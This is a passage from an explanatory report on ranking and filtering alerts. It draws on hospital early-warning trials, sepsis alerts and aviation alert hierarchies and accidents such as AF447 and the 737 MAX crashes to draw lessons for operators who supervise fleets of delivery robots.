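There are other reasons for caution about the size of CONCERN's effect. The trial randomized 74 units, not 60,893 patients, and patients in one unit share staff and habits, so there were far fewer independent comparisons than patients. Patients in units with CONCERN were about 25 percent more likely to move to intensive care, so the benefit may depend on having intensive care beds available. The physician Peter Liu advises hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before adopting such a system. Columbia reported that stays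 were more than half a day shorter, but a later correction puts the reduction at about 4 percent, which would equal half a day only if the average stay were more than 12 days.

Pooled randomized trials are less encouraging. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, combined six trials with 13,716 patients or stays in their main analysis of deaths. They left the CONCERN trial out of that analysis, apparently because it included intensive care units. The estimated odds of death were 22 percent higher with predictive models than with standard care, but the plausible range ran from 39 percent lower to more than double. For scores based on fixed rules, the estimated odds were 9 percent lower, and the range was equally wide. The researchers rated their confidence in all the comparisons as very low. The trials were too small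 to show whether the scores reduce deaths.

Randomization can also break down during a trial. In one trial that Yin and colleagues reviewed, staff tended to move patients who seemed sicker to beds where the risk display was on. A trial that put an aid at only some desks in a robot fleet's control room could have the same problem if operators passed difficult robots to colleagues at those desks.

### Alert fatigue

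In 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's sepsis alerts, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The article attributes this to alert fatigue, workload and the model's poor accuracy.

Staff responded far more often to TREWS. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that the system generated 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital visits. Staff entered an evaluation for 89 percent of the alerts, but for only 73 percent within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated. If a doctor needs 5 minutes to check an alert, finding each confirmed case takes about 13 minutes of checking. With the original Epic model, where one alert in eight was right, it would take about 40 minutes. This may explain part of the difference in response, but the systems also differed in their design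 and in the support hospitals gave them. For example, the TREWS developers worked closely with nurses and doctors.

Hospitals have found several ways to interrupt staff less often. At Kaiser Permanente, nurses at another site review alerts first to spare bedside staff unnecessary interruptions (Kaiser Permanente, 2020). CONCERN shows a score in the patient's record, which staff can open for details, and does not require a response. This causes little annoyance, but it helps only if staff look at the score.

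Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that suppresses further alerts about a patient for 8 hours after the first. The rule produced far fewer alerts, but the share that were correct stayed low. For a robot, 8 hours of silence would be dangerous, because the next alert might be about a different problem. A fleet could instead silence repeats only until the robot moves or the type of problem changes.

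### AI in emergency-department triage

In an emergency department, a triage nurse gives each arriving patient an urgency level. Software can suggest a level or warn that a patient may have a dangerous condition. The triage nurse's job is the hospital job most like a fleet operator's, because the nurse has to rank people who are all waiting at once.

The best evidence concerns sepsis alerts, a narrower aid than a suggested urgency level. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomized trial at one hospital in Thailand, where 68 percent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had a machine-learning alert, against about 60 percent without it. Yin and colleagues pooled this trial with another and could not tell whether alerts shortened the average time to antibiotics, with a plausible range from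 about 50 percent shorter to about 50 percent longer. A review of 18 studies, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, found a 19 percent lower risk of death where departments used alerts, but the alerts may not have caused the difference, since departments often train staff in the same period.

Faster antibiotics don't show whether nurses follow wrong suggestions. The TREWS figures are a partial answer, since staff rejected 62 percent of the alerts they evaluated and so were not approving everything. But the figures don't show how many confirmed alerts were wrong, because an alert counts as correct whenever staff confirmed it. They also leave out patients whom the software wrongly failed to flag and the staff then overlooked.

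To measure this properly, a hospital would need doctors who had not seen the software's suggestion to judge the right urgency level after each visit. It could then compare their judgment with the nurse's first choice, the suggestion and the final choice. Suppose the software suggests too low a level for 20 patients whom the nurse had first ranked correctly. If the nurse follows the suggestion for 6 of them, the aid has caused 6 delays. The laboratory experiments on automation bias give good reason to expect some such changes, and an audit of the model alone would miss them.

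### What robot fleets can copy

A company should test a detector on its own fleet before relying on it, and again after each large change. The Epic model's thresholds and accuracy varied between hospitals that treat the same disease with similar equipment. A detector's thresholds and accuracy may well vary more between robots that work in different cities, seasons and streets.

The company should also count separately the problems that the software found before any person knew about them. Suppose a fleet has 200 real problems in a month and the software flags 180 of them, or 90 percent. The software flagged 130 of those only after an operator had opened the robot's camera or a customer had called. It flagged 50 of the other 70 problems, so its useful detection rate is 71 percent. Random checks of robots without alerts would probably find more missed problems and lower that rate further.

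Each score should require a specific response from a named role, as with NEWS2. For example, a score of 3 might require an operator to check the robot within two minutes, and a score of 5 might require a senior operator to connect immediately and a technician to set out. If the software records the time of each response, managers can see which step is slow. This also exposes understaffing, since a company can't promise a two-minute response without enough people.

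Fleets can run better trials than hospitals at lower cost. A computer can switch an aid on or off at random each hour, and a company with constant traffic gets hundreds of comparable hours within a few weeks. Hours, rather than requests, are then the independent observations, as hospital units were in CONCERN. Where switching an aid off would be unsafe, a company can compare robots that scored just above the alert threshold with those just below it, since the two groups should be nearly alike except for the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this method on patients in four hospital units.

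### Where robots differ from patients

A delivery robot can often stop safely while it waits for help, so on a quiet pavement it needs a warning only before it does harm. Sepsis can't be paused, so hospitals need a warning hours ahead. The robot's software can also stop and ask for help on a weak suspicion, which wastes a few minutes if the suspicion is wrong, whereas a doctor who acts on a false sepsis alert may give antibiotics to somebody who doesn't need them.

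A remote operator may never look at a robot that raises no alert, whereas nurses visit patients regardless of what the software shows and can notice a missed case. Serious problems are also rarer in a mature fleet than sepsis is in a hospital, so a larger share of the same detector's alerts would be false.

Patients mostly get worse independently of one another, so a hospital that checks 4 to 8 alerts for each real case can plan its staffing around that figure. A robot fleet can't rely on an average in the same way if a power cut could affect many robots at once.

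The hospital evidence applies most directly to robots that can't stop safely, such as a car on a railway crossing or a drone with a failing battery. The drone needs an early warning, a named person to respond and somewhere to land, much as a deteriorating patient needs an early warning, a doctor and a bed.

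## Aviation rules and accident reports on ranking cockpit alerts

Airliner makers rank cockpit alerts before the aircraft carries passengers. The onboard software looks up each fault's place in this fixed hierarchy, which depends on how soon the crew has to respond. Unlike the computed urgency scores described earlier, it does not estimate the harm from each minute of delay.

### Warning, caution and advisory

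The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires three levels of alert in large transport aircraft. The rule, in *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), took effect in January 2011. It replaced a 1977 version written for cockpits with separate coloured lights.

| Level | What the crew must do | Colour | How the alert gets attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Know at once and act at once | Red | Through at least two senses, usually a light and a sound |
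| Caution | Know at once and act soon afterwards | Amber or yellow | Through at least two senses |
| Advisory | Know, and perhaps act later | Any except red or green | Usually a written message only |

Advisories may not be green because green usually means that a system is normal, according to *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the FAA guidance that accompanies the rule. In the first section's example, the robot driving along the road had a green tile only because it had raised no alert.

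The guidance recommends one tone for warnings in general, another for cautions and none for advisories. A few alerts, such as the fire bell, have their own sound, but the total number of sounds should stay below ten so that crews can tell them apart. The most urgent warnings use a voice that names the problem or the action, such as "Pull up", so that pilots don't have to look for a message. Each alert should lead the crew to the right response, which is usually a checklist. A condition that the crew doesn't need to know about should not raise an alert.

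### Terrain, wind shear and other aircraft

Several warnings can apply at once when an aircraft is near the ground. For example, it may be descending towards a hill in wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can force it down. The FAA's *AC 25-23* (2000), which covers terrain warning systems, calls for only one alert at a time and recommends an order for 21 of them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a similar list in *CS ACNS.E.TAWS.070 Failure mode* (2013). The table compares some of the ranks.

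| Alert | FAA rank | EASA rank |
|---|---|---|
| Warning: the aircraft is in wind shear | 1 | 1 |
| Warning: sinking too fast, pull up | 2 | 2 |
| Call that the aircraft has reached V1 on take-off | Not listed | 5 |
| Warning: terrain ahead, pull up | 4 | 7 |
| Warning: wind shear ahead | 5 | 8 |
| Caution: terrain ahead | 7 | 11 |
| Caution: banking too steeply | 18 | 22 |
| Instruction to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | 20 | May sound together with terrain callouts |

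An alert for wind shear the aircraft has already entered ranks above one for wind shear ahead, because the crew has less time. Time can even outweigh the alert level. V1 is the speed above which a crew can no longer safely abandon a take-off, and EASA classes the V1 call as an advisory. The call still ranks above the warning of terrain ahead, presumably because a late V1 call is useless.

The FAA's low rank for the collision instruction is harder to explain, since the FAA later counted it among the most urgent warnings. One plausible reason is that another aircraft, unlike terrain, can also turn away. EASA avoids ranking the collision and terrain alerts against each other by letting both sound. The two regulators did not settle on the same order, even though they had only about two dozen known alerts to rank and years to do it.

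The FAA exempts older aircraft whose systems can't rank one another's alerts, if the crew can still understand the words when two alerts sound together. The 2010 guidance advises against starting a voice message with "don't", because a pilot who misses that word hears the opposite, but one of the 21 ranked alerts is "Don't sink".

### Holding alerts back

Software can also hold back an alert, usually during take-off. This is called inhibition. Abandoning a take-off at high speed can be more dangerous than flying with a minor fault, so many airliners inhibit lesser alerts from about 80 knots until the aircraft is climbing away. The FAA recommends inhibition when an alert could dangerously distract the crew, when it adds nothing useful, or when one message can replace several.

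An "umbrella message" replaces alerts that share a cause. When an engine shuts down, its generator, hydraulic pump and air supply stop too, and the crew sees one message about the engine instead of one for each part. A "collector message" replaces related alerts with different causes, such as several open doors. It is particularly useful when the combination needs its own response. For example, the checklist for losing two hydraulic systems differs from the checklist for losing one, so the software should replace the two single messages with a collector message.

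Inhibition deliberately withholds an alert, and the FAA expects manufacturers to show by analysis and testing that this doesn't reduce safety. If pilots inhibit an alert by hand, the cockpit must clearly indicate that it is inhibited. The rule also requires that a control for silencing a faulty alert be hard to operate by habit.

Some pilots silence alerts that annoy them. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* describes an FAA notice about terrain warnings, which can sound repeatedly when a pilot flies low on purpose. Pilots who switch them off can fly a working aircraft into the ground, especially if the weather worsens. These are nuisance alerts, meaning the system works as designed but the alert is unnecessary at the time. The FAA distinguishes them from false alerts, which come from a broken alerting system. Better sensors would fix false alerts but not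 nuisance alerts.

### Dozens of messages on Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine of a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart minutes after take-off from Singapore, and the debris cut through wiring and other systems in the wing. The aircraft's monitoring system displayed dozens of messages, ranked by priority, with actions for the crew to take. The crew spent about 50 minutes working through them, then landed with all 469 people on board unhurt.

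The ranking set the order in which the crew worked through the list, but it could not shorten the list. Engineers can write an umbrella message only for a cause they have anticipated, and no message covered engine debris passing through a wing. The crew could spend 50 minutes on the list because the aircraft could still fly. There were also five pilots on the flight deck, who could give the aircraft far more attention than an operator supervising 40 robots could give any one of them.

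### A stall warning that stopped

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed probes, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots had let the aircraft stall, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), French investigators concluded that the successive failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the blocked probes quickly or find the right procedure.

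The stall warning sounded for almost a minute and then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The warning depends on sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The software treated their readings as invalid below a measured speed of 60 knots, to prevent false warnings when there is too little airflow for the sensors to work. The aircraft was falling so steeply that its measured speed dropped below that limit. When the pilot lowered the nose, which is how to recover from a stall, the measured speed rose and the warning started again, only to stop when the nose came back up.

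Fleet software could easily reproduce this flaw. If a robot loses its position signal, the software can no longer calculate whether the robot has left its route, and a simple program would clear the "off route" alarm. The operator would see the robot return to normal just as its position became unknown. The display needs a separate state, never shown in green, for robots that the software can't assess.

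### One bad sensor on the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed soon after take-off, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both, the left angle-of-attack sensor read far higher than the right, by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and 59 on the Ethiopian. The wrong reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced messages that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. It also activated MCAS, software that adjusted the tail to push the nose down.

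The crews needed to use two cutout switches that disconnect the motor moving the tail, but the alerts did not indicate this. The most urgent alert, the stall warning, was false, so ranking the alerts by urgency would have put the wrong problem first.

A different crew met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They went through three checklists, including the one with the cutout switches, and landed safely. On the accident flight, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes after the crew finally retracted the flaps. The crew countered each push until the last few.

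Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem quickly and respond correctly. It tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but without the stick shaker and other alerts that a bad sensor would also trigger. On this basis, it rated the hazard "major", two categories below "catastrophic". The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots. A robot company would make the same mistake if it timed operators on one alarm at a time and then assumed they would respond as quickly in a power cut, when many alarms go off together.

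After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an emergency change to the flight manual, which described the fault and instructed pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and moved them there, but by then the pilots had to pull constantly on the controls to keep the plane level. The recorded data suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A single clear action is much less useful once the situation is hard to recover from. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and notes that training, design and experience also affect how pilots respond.

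Since 2011, the FAA had required that crews be able to understand alerts even when several occur together, but Boeing's tests of this hazard did not include simultaneous alerts.

### What regulators have changed

The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations in September 2019. Several concern testing, including one that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could produce when they predict how pilots will respond. In two of the recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop design standards for tools close to triage software, which would show pilots more clearly which failure to deal with first, and then to require such tools on transport aircraft.

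The FAA certified the 737 MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026), which calls it the first airliner certified to the full extent of a 2020 US law on aircraft safety. That law added requirements for safety assessments and for evaluating how crews use the aircraft. The FAA had cleared the smaller MAX 7 in August, according to WBJB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

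By October 2029, existing MAX aircraft must have a system that deals with wrong angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. Newly certified 737 models must have these protections from October 2027.

Both changes address problems seen in the two crashes. The first should stop one bad sensor from setting off the whole group of alerts. The second lets a crew end a false stall warning that might otherwise last the entire flight, as it did on the Lion Air aircraft's flight before the crash. Neither is a general tool for ranking failures. The retrofit deadline is 11 years after the first crash, and fleet companies can update their software much faster.

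French investigators had made a related request after the Air France crash, asking EASA to study a dedicated warning that would help crews understand such a failure. Their file lists the response as "partially adequate" and the recommendation as closed in February 2019.

### Six alarms in a robot fleet

The cockpit levels carry over to a fleet most easily when software ranks alarms by the time left to act. Suppose an operator returns from another task to eight messages. Three come from robots waiting at the same dark traffic light, so the software combines them into one alarm, as an umbrella message would, leaving six alarms. The San Francisco outage produced the same kind of repeated question on a much larger scale. In this example, the company calls an alarm a warning if two minutes or less remain, a caution if up to ten minutes remain, and an advisory otherwise. The table lists the six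 alarms in order of arrival.

| Alarm | Level | Time left to act | Operator's time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A van blocks a robot's path | Advisory | 25 minutes, until the delivery is late | 1 minute |
| A robot's parcel lid won't close | Advisory | 15 minutes, until rain is due | 1 minute |
| Three robots at a dark traffic light block a kerb ramp | Caution | 7 minutes, until a nearby school closes | 2 minutes |
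| A drone's battery is low | Caution | 3.5 minutes, until it can't reach a landing site | 1 minute |
| A robot's wheel is caught in a tram track | Warning | 2 minutes, until the tram | 30 seconds |
| A robot has stopped in a cycle lane behind a blind bend | Warning | 45 seconds, until a cyclist is likely | 30 seconds |

If the operator worked in order of arrival, they would reach the robots at the traffic light in time but finish with the drone after 5 minutes, the tram track after 5.5 and the cycle lane after 6. The last three would be too late.

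Sorting by level alone would save the robot in the tram track. But if the operator handled alerts within each level in order of arrival, the robot in the cycle lane would wait a minute and the drone four minutes, and help would still come too late for both. The FAA's rule requires ranking within the warning and caution levels where necessary, as it is here.

Sorting by time left puts the cycle lane first, then the tram track, the drone, the traffic light, the lid and the van. The operator finishes them after 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 minutes, all in time. If the three robots at the traffic light had needed separate answers, the last of the three would have come after 8 minutes, a minute too late.

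If any order meets every deadline, taking alarms in order of least time left does too. The proof swaps neighbouring alarms, as the proof of Smith's rule does. Moving the alarm with less time left ahead of its neighbour can't make either late, because both still finish by the earlier of their two deadlines.

This order can work badly when the operator can't meet every deadline. If freeing the wheel takes 3 minutes instead of 30 seconds, the tram will come before the wheel is free. An operator who keeps trying finishes after 3.5 minutes and then loses the drone as well. The software should compare the time left with the time needed for each alarm, and escalate any that the operator can't resolve in time. In this case, a colleague could call the tram company while the operator lands the drone.

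This order ignores how bad the outcome would be, as does the earlier rule that sorts robots by the time until they stop. Cockpit alert levels largely avoid this problem because they concern the safety of the aircraft. A fleet could do the same by reserving red and amber for alarms about harm to people or loss of a robot, and treating every late delivery as an advisory.

### One aircraft and many robots

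The hierarchy works in a cockpit partly because two unrelated emergencies rarely coincide. Suppose each robot in a fleet raises a warning once every 10 hours, and each warning takes a minute to settle. An operator with 40 robots gets four warnings an hour, and about one in 15 arrives while the operator is still busy with another, or about one every four hours. With a single robot this would happen once in 6,000 hours, because the number of coincidences grows with the square of the number of robots. A fleet operator therefore often can't act on a warning at once, although a pilot nearly always can.

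Aircraft alerts also come from a limited list of faults, and engineers have studied each one and linked it to a response. A robot's "path blocked" message can mean a parked van, a fire hose or a child who has fallen over, so engineers can't give it a fixed alert level. In the worked example, the software needed the tram timetable to rank the stuck wheel as a warning. Without the timetable, it might have ranked the alarm as an advisory, and the operator would have finished with it after 4 minutes at best, two minutes after the tram arrived.

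A company could rank every unrecognized situation as a caution, so that a person at least looks at it soon. If 30 of these alarms arrive in an hour and each takes 30 seconds to check, the operator spends a quarter of the hour on them. That may be acceptable in a new service area, but more alarms would cause alert fatigue. The alarms would also have the same amber ranking as the drone's battery alert.

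Inhibition needs the most adjustment. During take-off, the whole aircraft is in the same phase, so one rule can cover all its alerts. A fleet's robots are all in different phases, so inhibition should depend on whether the operator is busy with something urgent. Software could hold back advisories while the operator frees a robot from a tram track, but it would have to keep counting down the time left on each one, because the alarm about the open lid stops being an advisory after five minutes.
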